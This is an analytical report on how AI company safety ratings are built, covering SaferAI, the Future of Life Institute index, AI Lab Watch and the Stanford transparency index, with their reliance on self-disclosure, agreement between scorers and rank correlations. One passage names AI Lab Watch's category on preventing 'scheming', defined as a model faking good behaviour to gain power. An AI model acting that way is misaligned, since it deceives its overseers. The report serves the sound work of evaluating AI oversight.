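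Stelling and colleagues explain why the later ratings count only frameworks. A framework commits a company to doing something in future, while a paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic published work in 2022 on open-ended attempts to find flaws in its models, but if its framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company kept doing it. Counting everything a company publishes also favours large companies that publish a lot, and system cards are hard to mark consistently because they vary so much, even within one company.

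These are sensible reasons, but the change means that a company can avoid a low score by not publishing a framework. In 2024, SaferAI could rate Mistral's risk management as very weak. Mistral then failed to publish the framework it had promised, so it doesn't appear in the study, while Cohere, which did publish one, is at the bottom with 8%. A reader who sees only the table might conclude that Cohere is the worst of the companies that promised a framework.

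The change also means that the two sets of scores can't be read as a trend. Even between editions that use only frameworks, a new document can change a score substantially. xAI scored 5% for risk identification in SaferAI's July 2025 marks, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), and 22% in the study. By then xAI had published its August framework, which sets out five steps that someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Stelling and colleagues call this the best example in the industry.

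### The scores since then

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI used SaferAI's evidence in its own index that month, but FLI's reviewers did the scoring, so its grades for safety frameworks are not a substitute for SaferAI's new percentages.

The study's scores are out of date for at least three of the top five companies. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that drops the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short, and the policy had reached version 3.2 by the end of April. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues left out because the older policy was more comprehensive. Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. As of June 2026,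 OpenAI and xAI still had the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

Some of the changes should raise scores. Google DeepMind got only 25% for its danger thresholds because it had a single level for most risks, and it has since added a lower level for some. Meta now uses benchmark results to decide whether a model is high-risk for cyberattacks, a kind of measurable threshold that most companies lacked. Anthropic's change could lower its score, because it had received 50% for its old promise to pause, the joint highest mark on that criterion. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point, so a small net loss would have put OpenAI first.

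## How much do the ratings rest on what companies disclose about themselves?

SaferAI scores only companies' safety frameworks, so its percentages depend entirely on what the companies write. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses more kinds of evidence, but most of it still comes from the companies.

In the July 2026 index, the Safety Frameworks grades are based on company documents, and the Risk Assessment grades mostly on system cards, in which developers describe their own tests. Most of the evidence from outsiders is in Current Harms, where four of the nine indicators are scores on benchmarks built by universities and non-profits. The record of safety incidents in that section also comes largely from courts and the press. Under even weighting, the four benchmarks make up about 7% of a company's overall score (4/54).

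Information Sharing is a special case because it measures disclosure itself. Anyone can check, for example, that OpenAI doesn't publish its system prompts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford rating of openness, has gone further by using reports that companies wrote about themselves.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation.

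### Counting the evidence in one domain

Governance and Accountability is a good domain for a count because it has only four indicators, and FLI's grading sheet links to a source for most facts. Four indicators and nine companies make 36 entries. This is where the information in them came from:

| Indicator | Company's own words | Company and press | Press, courts or leaks | Legal form only | Nothing found |
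|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company structure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Whistleblowing policy: transparency | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whistleblowing policy: quality | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whistleblowing track record | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Thirteen entries contain almost no information. Six of them consist only of the words "for-profit company", and the other seven record that FLI found nothing. Of the remaining 23 entries, 16 (70%) rest on the company's own statements. A few entries could be classified differently. For example, Anthropic's track record is counted among the 16 because the entry lists two things the company announced, plus the absence of any reported incident.

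None of the nine entries contains anything an outsider measured. In its notes on best practice, FLI asks for an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but no entry has one.

The companies supply nearly all the evidence about their own policies, but nearly all the evidence about how they treat people who complain comes from journalists, courts and leakers. Outside evidence can contradict what a company says about itself. In May 2024, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to the public as well as to its shareholders. It was still claiming that status in court a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the change became public only after that.

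Press evidence also has problems. FLI found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that nothing happened or that journalists didn't investigate. Some press reports also have little to do with AI safety. Google DeepMind's entry, for example, includes a retaliation claim that a judge dismissed. The claimant, a sales employee at Google UK, had reported a manager for showing clients a nude photo of his wife.

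### Careful but silent, talkative but unreliable

When ratings rely on self-disclosure, a careful company that says little can get a low mark, and a company that makes detailed promises can get a high mark even if it breaks them.

FLI's scores for whistleblowing policies probably contain the first error. Its staff rate each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and give a 0 if they have no information. One item is whether employees can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigators. Anthropic got 10, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI got 0. But California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. FLI lists this requirement in the same grading sheet. The law covers only some reports, while FLI's item covers a company's whole policy. Still, unless all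 four companies are breaking the law, at least some of them have a channel and got a 0 because FLI found no description of it.

Mistral says on its website that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it hasn't published the policy. FLI gave it 0.5 out of 10 for quality, and would have given the same score however good the policy was.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows the second error. xAI put the model out without the model card (a report on its abilities and tests) that its framework had promised, and published one the following month. SaferAI marks whether a framework contains a commitment, so the missing card couldn't lower xAI's score. Its method would have given the same marks the day before the launch and the day after. FLI is better placed to notice such a failure, because its Risk Assessment domain covers tests that a company has actually run.

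FLI's reviewers do object to broken promises, but their objections are hard to see in the grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in July. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, although a reviewer said the company had also backslid on pausing. Both companies had published new versions of their frameworks and may deserve credit for the improvements. If the panel took off marks for the weaker promises, it added at least as many for other parts of the frameworks.

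Axios reported that the reviewers accused four companies of weakening their promises to pause. Those companies are also the top four in the index. DeepSeek and Mistral, which rank lower, have no safety framework, so they had no such promise to weaken.

### What the survey adds

FLI tries to fill some of the gaps with a 35-question survey, which it emailed to the companies on 20 April 2026. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. For the first index, in November 2024, two of the six companies answered. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five of eight companies a win for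 transparency.

Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators and adds at most about 0.07 grade points to the overall grade under even weighting. The content of the answers can matter more. Google's whistleblowing policy isn't public, so FLI scored it from Google's survey answers. It got 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as the 5.7 for Anthropic, whose policy is public. Google got 10 and Anthropic got 0 for protecting employees who go to the media as a last resort. Google's policy may well be better on this point, but outsiders can't read it to check.

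Candid answers can also count against a company. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers had finished their work on its model after employees were already using it widely. It also said it had no written policy of notifying an outside body if a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. FLI recommends that OpenAI change both practices. If OpenAI had left those questions blank, FLI would have had less to criticise, so a company that wants a better grade has a reason to answer selectively.

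FLI also seems to have mixed up some of the answers. One question was whether the company released the same version of its model that it had tested. The answer printed for OpenAI is about "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and the same text appears under Google DeepMind. FLI probably pasted Google's answer into OpenAI's column. The reviewers received the survey results along with the grading sheets, so they may have seen the same mistake.

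### Does answering raise a company's grade?

Two cases look like natural experiments. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered. In 2026, xAI stopped answering and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

The 2024 ratings show little about how answering the questionnaire affects a company's score. Companies chose whether to answer, and a company that publishes little has more to gain from answering than one like Anthropic, which already publishes long reports on its models. Any difference in scores between the two companies that answered and the four that didn't could come from what they had published elsewhere. It was also the first edition, so xAI has no score from before it took part to compare with.

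The 2026 case looks like a better test of whether survey answers affect grades, because xAI had answered before and then stopped. Its grades fell from a C to a D in Information Sharing and from a D to an F in Governance, the domains where survey answers should matter most. But DeepSeek, which apparently answered neither survey, fell even further, from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's December scores to 0.47 in July, and its grades dropped in the same two domains. Z.ai kept answering, though it skipped the questions on whistleblowing, and still went from a D to an F in Governance.

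So something other than the survey probably lowered grades at the bottom of the table. Under even weighting, losing the credit for taking part can explain at most 0.07 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. FLI also still used xAI's December responses in July to score its whistleblowing policy, which got 1.0 out of 10. A new panel member and SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February may have contributed to the lower grades.

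FLI could measure how much the survey answers affect a company's grade by giving some reviewers all the evidence and others the same evidence without the survey answers, then comparing their grades. With seven reviewers the result would be rough, but it would be better than guessing from xAI's fall in the ratings.

### Is secrecy itself a failing?

Raters can reply that a company deserves a low grade for hiding its safety practices. FLI makes versions of this argument in its grading sheets. A private whistleblowing policy can contain restrictive terms that outsiders won't see, and experts can't easily verify claims about a model's safeguards without knowing what instructions it receives.

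The reply is correct for practices that work better when they are public. A contractor or former employee can't follow a reporting procedure that only current staff can read, and other developers can't learn from a near miss they never hear about.

Security is different because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help a thief. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), so FLI doesn't assess it. A company could have the best protection in the industry and get no credit for it, but penalising companies for not disclosing would push them to reveal information they should keep private.

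Even where secrecy deserves a penalty, FLI can apply it twice. A company that keeps its whistleblowing policy private loses marks on two of the four governance indicators, first for transparency and then for quality, where missing information scores 0. Google largely avoided the second penalty by answering the survey, without publishing anything.

The reply would also be stronger if companies with more to show behaved better, but FLI's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do. Meta got 4.7 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy, well above the five companies ranked below it. But it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0 for their policies and have no reported cases of this kind, though reporters may just have covered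 them less.

FLI could treat undisclosed items more fairly by publishing a range, scoring them as 0 for the low end and 10 for the high end. Mistral's whistleblowing policy would then get somewhere between 0.5 and more than 9, which would show readers that FLI knows almost nothing about it. Companies would still have a reason to disclose, because only disclosure could raise the low end.

### What could replace self-disclosure

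New laws force companies to disclose more, but mostly let them describe themselves. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer writes these documents and pays for the work behind them. The law's fines can penalize broken promises. If they had applied in July 2025, xAI could have been fined up to $1 million for Grok 4's missing model card. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether its tests were any good.

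New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Regulators there will also depend on what companies tell them.

State laws may also face federal opposition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws, possibly by withholding funding or going to court.

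Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice report to the EU AI Office. They have to describe how they intend a model to behave, include its system prompt, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The office can question them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. But companies don't have to publish everything they send, so Mistral may have told the EU a good deal that FLI can't see.

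Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company had run the tests it described and followed its own framework. That would expose companies that didn't do what they said, and would let those that disclose little show that they had, without publishing confidential details. It wouldn't show whether the framework was strict enough. Auditors may also be lenient if developers choose and pay them, as companies usually do for financial audits, because an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

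In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Evaluators inside a company could check far more than a rater who reads its website. But these promises are voluntary, and earlier that year Anthropic had dropped another voluntary promise, about pausing.

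The companies' current arrangements with outside testers raise questions about payment that also apply to the new ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that three of its testers have no financial ties to it: the American and British governments' AI institutes, and METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gives testers free credits to use its models, but doesn't consider these a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

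Companies can influence outside testers through control over publication as well as through money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their reports include about outside tests, and OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish the results of tests done before a model's release. METR published one such report and noted that OpenAI's review hadn't changed the report's conclusions. Unless embedded evaluators had the right to publish without permission, raters would still be grading what the company chose to release.

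## Would another assessor using the same method give the same score?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) don't seem to have published how closely their assessors agree, so outsiders can't tell whether another assessor would give the same score. The best evidence comes from researchers, mostly at Stanford, who rated AI companies using yes-or-no questions. They found that two scorers gave different answers to between a tenth and a quarter of the questions.

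### When two people score the same company

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) rated ten developers on how much they disclose. It gave each developer a point for every "yes" on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer reveals the size of its main model. Two researchers separately scored all 1,000 combinations of developer and indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.67.

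*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the same indicators but asked 14 companies to write reports on themselves, partly because public information often related only indirectly to an indicator, which made scoring more subjective. The two scorers agreed on 85.3% of scores. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), rewrote most of the indicators and scored 13 companies, and agreement rose to 89.4%.

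Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a similar method to check whether 16 companies had kept their promises on safety, security and public trust. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the four authors scored every item separately, each giving a source and a quotation for every mark. They agreed on 363 of 480 items, or 75.6%.

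| Ratings | Items | Disagreements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 (estimate) |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | about 0.51 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that both scorers said yes equally often, at a rate matching the average company score. For 2025, this is the average before companies responded to their scores. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published 0.67.

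Chance inflates raw agreement most when there are only two possible answers. In 2023, the scorers of the transparency index would have agreed on about 55% of items by chance. Two people picking at random from SaferAI's seven possible marks would match only one time in seven.

Some items were also very easy to score. In 2023, 18 of the 100 indicators were not met by any company, so the final answer was no for 180 items. If the scorers agreed on all of those, they agreed on only 82% of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe their 75.6% as "substantial agreement", but it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, which is only moderate on the scale that Bommasani and colleagues used to call 0.67 substantial.

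In 2023, the scorers disagreed on about 15 items per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, their totals for a company would typically differ by about 4 points out of 100 (the square root of 15). If the same scorer was more generous every time, the totals would differ by about 15. The published scores ran from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta, so a 4-point difference would not have changed who came last. It could easily have reversed the order of OpenAI and Stability AI, which were one point apart.

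### Why the scorers disagreed

The White House study had the lowest agreement, more likely because of how its indicators were worded than because its scorers were careless. Wang and colleagues took the indicators word for word from the companies' promises, and they say the ambiguity of those promises was a core source of disagreement. Carelessness is unlikely because the study borrowed its method from the transparency index, and Klyman and Bommasani worked on both.

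For example, Meta got the point for the companies' promise to protect children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But Meta also encrypts messages on its platforms in a way that prevents detection of child sexual exploitation, so another assessor could reasonably have refused the point. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did things that worked against them. This rule made their scoring more consistent but also more lenient.

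The three editions of the transparency index also suggest that assessors agree more often when the indicators are worded more specifically. Asking companies to write their own reports in 2024 hardly changed the agreement rate. The rate rose by four percentage points in 2025, after Wan and colleagues made many of the indicators stricter and more specific. Previously, a company could get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, even an incomplete one. Now it has to list the abilities it optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must have released the code and prompts.

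This isn't a controlled comparison, because the companies also changed and the team had two more years of practice. But two assessors using SaferAI's or FLI's method would probably agree less often than the Stanford scorers did, because they have to make harder judgements than whether a company has released its code. SaferAI's assessors choose between marks such as 50% and 75%, and FLI's decide whether everything a company does on governance adds up to a C or a B.

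### Settling a disagreement can hide it

When the two scorers of the transparency index disagreed about an item, they discussed it until they agreed. In the White House study, all four authors joined the discussion. Discussion is a good way to catch slips, and Bommasani and colleagues say that disagreements often arose because one researcher had overlooked relevant information. But when scorers disagree about how to interpret an indicator, a different pair might settle on the opposite answer. Readers see only a single final score, so they can't tell which items were close.

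The companies then had a chance to object. In 2023, eight of the ten contested an average of 8.75 marks each and gained an average of 1.25 points. In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies responded, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends on how much work it puts into answering the raters. The first scores weren't necessarily wrong, because much of the 2025 increase came from companies clarifying or adding to what they had disclosed.

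Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong if they work from the same incomplete evidence. Six companies didn't submit reports, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search for it too. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the humans had found on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so the team checked its findings before adding them to the evidence. Without the agent, the two scorers might have agreed just as often while missing the same facts.

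FLI's reviewers have the same problem, because they all work from the same grading sheets and survey results. If all seven missed the apparent mix-up in OpenAI's survey answers, they could all give OpenAI the same wrong grade.

### When outsiders rescored a model

Two assessments of the same model can give very different scores. In the 2023 transparency index, the index team gave 53 out of 100, one point behind Meta, to BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research collaboration called BigScience that the team listed under the company Hugging Face. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open AI models, gave BLOOM-Z 85% in its published critique of the index.

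Some of the gap comes from alleged factual errors. The index team marked BLOOM-Z down for not reporting who owned the computers used to train it, but EleutherAI says the BLOOM-Z paper contains this information. Other points depend on how one reads the indicators. EleutherAI counts at least seven points that BLOOM-Z lost for lacking policies on users and model behaviour, which EleutherAI thinks the model's licence already covers. It also argues that more than ten indicators don't make sense for a research model that anyone can download. For example, Hugging Face can't know what fraction of the applications built on the model belong to each industry.

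In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index team said it would give points to a developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might accuse them of. The team also said that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six for GPT-4, whose weights are secret.

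If scorers assume that a research group doesn't collect user data, they are guessing, and different scorers will guess differently. Requiring a written statement makes the scoring more repeatable, but a group can then lose points for not denying something it obviously doesn't do.

The critics acknowledge that they weren't neutral, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Their score also changed. Lambert (2023) posted a version of the same critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, that gives BLOOM-Z 87%. According to EleutherAI's version, an earlier draft overlooked a point the index gives for releasing weights. So there is no reason to treat 85% as the correct score.

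Still, the gap between 53 and 85 is 32 points, while two members of the index team would typically differ by 4. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what the index should measure, which is a question of validity, but part comes from people reading the same indicators differently. The Stanford scorers belonged to the team that wrote the indicators and probably shared assumptions about them that outsiders didn't, so their agreement rates are likely to overstate how well an outsider could reproduce their scores.

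EleutherAI also suggested using disagreements between scorers to add error bars to the index. This would have been easy because the team had already counted the disagreements, and it would have discouraged readers from giving much weight to a one-point lead. But error bars a few points wide would not have come close to 85.

### What SaferAI and FLI do instead

At SaferAI, one researcher scored all the companies on a given dimension, and two others reviewed the scores until little disagreement remained. This is better than relying on one person and should catch most obvious mistakes. But a reviewer who has already read a colleague's score and reasoning is likely to be influenced by them. SaferAI also can't calculate an agreement rate, because nobody produced a second set of scores without seeing the first.

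An outsider could score a company using SaferAI's method, because SaferAI publishes its criteria and the reasoning behind every mark. Suppose the outsider differed from SaferAI by one step, or about 20 percentage points, on a third of the 65 criteria. If all the criteria counted equally and the differences went in random directions, the company's overall score would typically move by about 1.4 points. If the outsider was stricter every time they differed, the score would fall by nearly 7 points.

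FLI has the opposite problem. Its reviewers grade separately, so FLI could calculate their agreement, but outsiders can't because the individual grades are confidential.

### A hypothetical error for FLI's grades

We can still calculate how large the error would be under different assumptions. Suppose five reviewers grade a company on governance, and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the distance from a C to a B-. The number of reviewers and the spread are invented for this example. The standard error of the domain score would be 0.7 divided by the square root of five, or about 0.31, which is roughly the difference between a C and a C+.

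If the errors in the six domains are independent, a harsh result in one will often cancel a generous result in another, and the standard error of the overall score is 0.31 divided by the square root of six, or about 0.13. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel, and the standard error stays at 0.31.

If the spread is close to 0.7, FLI's true figure probably lies between these extremes. Many of the same people grade several domains, and a grader who is strict about governance is probably strict about risk assessment too. If the errors in any two domains had a correlation of 0.5, the overall standard error would be about 0.24.

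A strict reviewer distorts the grades more than the ranking. If one of the five reviewers marks every company a grade point lower, each company's score in that domain falls by 0.2 and the order stays the same. But if she is harsh only towards Mistral, perhaps because she distrusts open models, only Mistral's score falls, and the company may drop in the ranking.

So the error in the gap between two companies' scores depends on why the reviewers disagree. If the whole spread of 0.7 came from some reviewers being stricter with every company, the gap in a domain would have no error. If none of it came from such differences in strictness, and the reviewers' errors on the two companies were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be 0.44, larger than for either company's score alone.

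A reviewer who is equally strict with every company can still distort the ratings. The scale stops at 0, so she can't take a full point off a company that would otherwise have got 0.5, and the companies at the bottom end up closer together. She can also push a company below the boundary for a letter grade. If she joins the panel between two editions, every company will seem to have got worse.

### How to reduce the error

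Adding reviewers reduces the standard error slowly. FLI, which relies on volunteers, would need 20 reviewers per domain instead of five to halve it in the example.

Clearer grading instructions would probably be cheaper. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for safety frameworks with seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Graders score a framework on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They would answer narrower questions than FLI's reviewers, who give one letter for a domain with up to ten indicators. But deciding whether a framework is credible still takes judgement, and Alaga and colleagues didn't test whether graders who use the rubric agree.

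They also suggest applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts first grade alone, then see the group's anonymous grades and reasons, and grade again. This would suit FLI, because a reviewer who had overlooked a document could correct their grade anonymously. But some reviewers might change their grades just to fit in, so FLI should report the spread of first-round grades as well as the final result.

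Raters can also choose criteria that are clear enough to score consistently but reveal almost nothing about how responsibly a company behaves. For example, all 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index got the points for publishing a change log and terms of use. EleutherAI had warned that companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents that match the checklist.

The most useful next step would be to measure the error directly. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in the 2024 edition that future scorers could come from outside the research team. SaferAI could try this on a small scale by having an outsider score three frameworks against its criteria without seeing its marks. This would give SaferAI 195 marks to compare with its own.

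FLI could ask its July 2026 panel to regrade a few companies on the December 2025 evidence. DeepSeek would be a good choice because its score fell by more than half between the two editions. If the July panel gave it about 0.5 on the December evidence too, most of the fall would have come from the graders rather than from anything DeepSeek did.

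## Do different raters rank the companies in the same order?

Raters mostly agree on which companies belong at the top and near the bottom. Anthropic comes first in all the main ratings. Among the five large Western developers that all the raters cover, xAI comes last or next to last. They disagree about the companies in between, especially Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Two more raters

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) uses public information to score companies on whether they are taking actions that could prevent extreme risks, grouped into seven categories. Stein-Perlman weighted the categories by how much he thought they mattered and how much the evidence could reveal. Risk assessment counts for 27% of the total, preventing "scheming" (a model faking good behaviour to gain power) for 21%, and safety research for 14%. In July 2025 the overall scores ran from 27% for Anthropic to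 1% for DeepSeek.

Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When he announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checks whether companies have kept the promises they made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. This is narrower than safety in general. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they have none to keep, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can still give them low grades.

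### The rankings side by side

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have all scored the same five companies. The number in brackets is each company's place among the five:

| Company | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) |
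| Meta | 1.06 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 3% (5) |

SaferAI and FLI's July 2026 index rank five companies in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have the same place in both lists, while Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. For n companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × the sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − (6 × 2) / 120 = 0.90.

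FLI's December 2025 index had the same order as its July 2025 one, with xAI ahead of Meta. Using that order, Meta's places in the two raters' rankings differ by two, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's differ by one each. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / 120 = 0.70.

The correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.90 only because Meta overtook xAI in FLI's index, where they were less than 0.15 grade points apart in December. SaferAI's order could change just as easily, because one percentage point separates Anthropic from OpenAI and the same gap separates Meta from Google DeepMind. Swapping Meta and Google DeepMind would raise the correlation with FLI's July 2026 order to 1, while swapping Anthropic and OpenAI instead would lower it to 0.80. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, which could easily have changed the correlation again.

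Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders. Fourteen of these have a correlation of at least 0.70 with FLI's list, so a rater who shuffled the names at random would do that well about 12% of the time. Only five orders, about 4%, have a correlation of 0.90 or more. A correlation that high is therefore fairly good evidence that the two raters' rankings are related, which few people doubted. But five companies are too few to show how closely the raters agree.

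AI Lab Watch's ranking has a correlation of 0.70 with SaferAI's, 0.80 with that of FLI's index from the same month, and 0.90 with that of FLI's index a year later. Adding DeepSeek, which is easy to rank and came last in both, raises the 0.80 to 0.89, even though the two raters agree no better about the other five companies.

Much of the agreement between raters comes from Anthropic and xAI, which are easy to place. When only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are ranked, the correlation between SaferAI and FLI's July 2026 index falls to 0.5, and the correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is −0.5. Correlations among three companies mean very little on their own, but these are the companies readers would most need help ranking.

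### Is Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, with scores of 21% and 20%, but AI Lab Watch ranks Meta lower. Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's scores, report that AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% (a July 2025 copy of the site has 21% for Google DeepMind). They attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments in safety frameworks, whereas other raters also count things like research and model cards. They say Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company discretion. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, gave much the same reason in July 2025, saying that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments.

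The category scores on AI Lab Watch support part of this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta there by about 16 points. Risk assessment, which credits tests that a company has carried out, accounts for 7.6 of those points, and safety research for 3.9. Together these two categories make up 70% of the gap, and SaferAI gives no credit for completed tests or published research. On AI Lab Watch, Meta got 28% for safety research, 0% in four of the seven categories, and almost nothing in the other two.

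The order also changed within SaferAI's own ratings after it narrowed their scope to frameworks. Google DeepMind was ahead of Meta in October 2024, but Meta was ahead under the narrower scope. Meta only published its framework in February 2025, though, so it might have gained on Google DeepMind under the old method too.

FLI's grades for Safety Frameworks are a better test because they cover the same subject as SaferAI's ratings. If scope explained the whole disagreement, FLI's reviewers should also have put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on these grades. The two companies tied at D+ in July 2025, but in December Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+, about one grade point apart. FLI had collected its evidence by 8 November 2025, and both companies rewrote their frameworks in April 2026, so FLI's reviewers and SaferAI were probably judging the same versions.

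The gap between the companies was also about one grade point in FLI's overall index that December, when Google DeepMind got a C and Meta got a D, so looking only at frameworks hadn't helped Meta. It did help in July 2026, when Meta got a C- for its new framework and Google DeepMind got a C. Google DeepMind was still ahead, but by less than in the overall scores.

In an older comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored written company policies against 42 practices and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. These were different policies, written for the British government, but again a rater that looked only at what the companies had written rated Google DeepMind higher.

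The details that Stelling and colleagues offer don't explain Meta's lead very well either. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on risk modelling, at 41%. But it leads Google DeepMind by only one point on risk identification as a whole, 23% to 22%, partly because Google DeepMind did well on covering known types of risk. Monitoring belongs to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20%. Meta's better monitoring commitments may have narrowed that gap, but they can't explain its overall lead.

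Meta's lead comes from the other two dimensions, risk analysis (27% to Google DeepMind's 21%) and governance (15% to 11%). Meta got 75% for defining its risk tolerance in words, and Google DeepMind got 10%. That criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score, so the difference is worth 1.5 points, more than Meta's one-point lead. If SaferAI had given both companies the same mark on that criterion, Google DeepMind would have been third of the five and Meta fourth, as in FLI's latest index.

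SaferAI's explanation is right about why AI Lab Watch shows such a large gap, but it doesn't explain why SaferAI and FLI's reviewers disagree about the frameworks themselves. They seem to disagree about how good the two documents are.

### The raters borrow from one another

Agreement between the AI raters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently, because the Future of Life Institute draws on the work of two others. It uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for Safety Frameworks. For Existential Safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research, and adds newer papers and companies that the list didn't cover.

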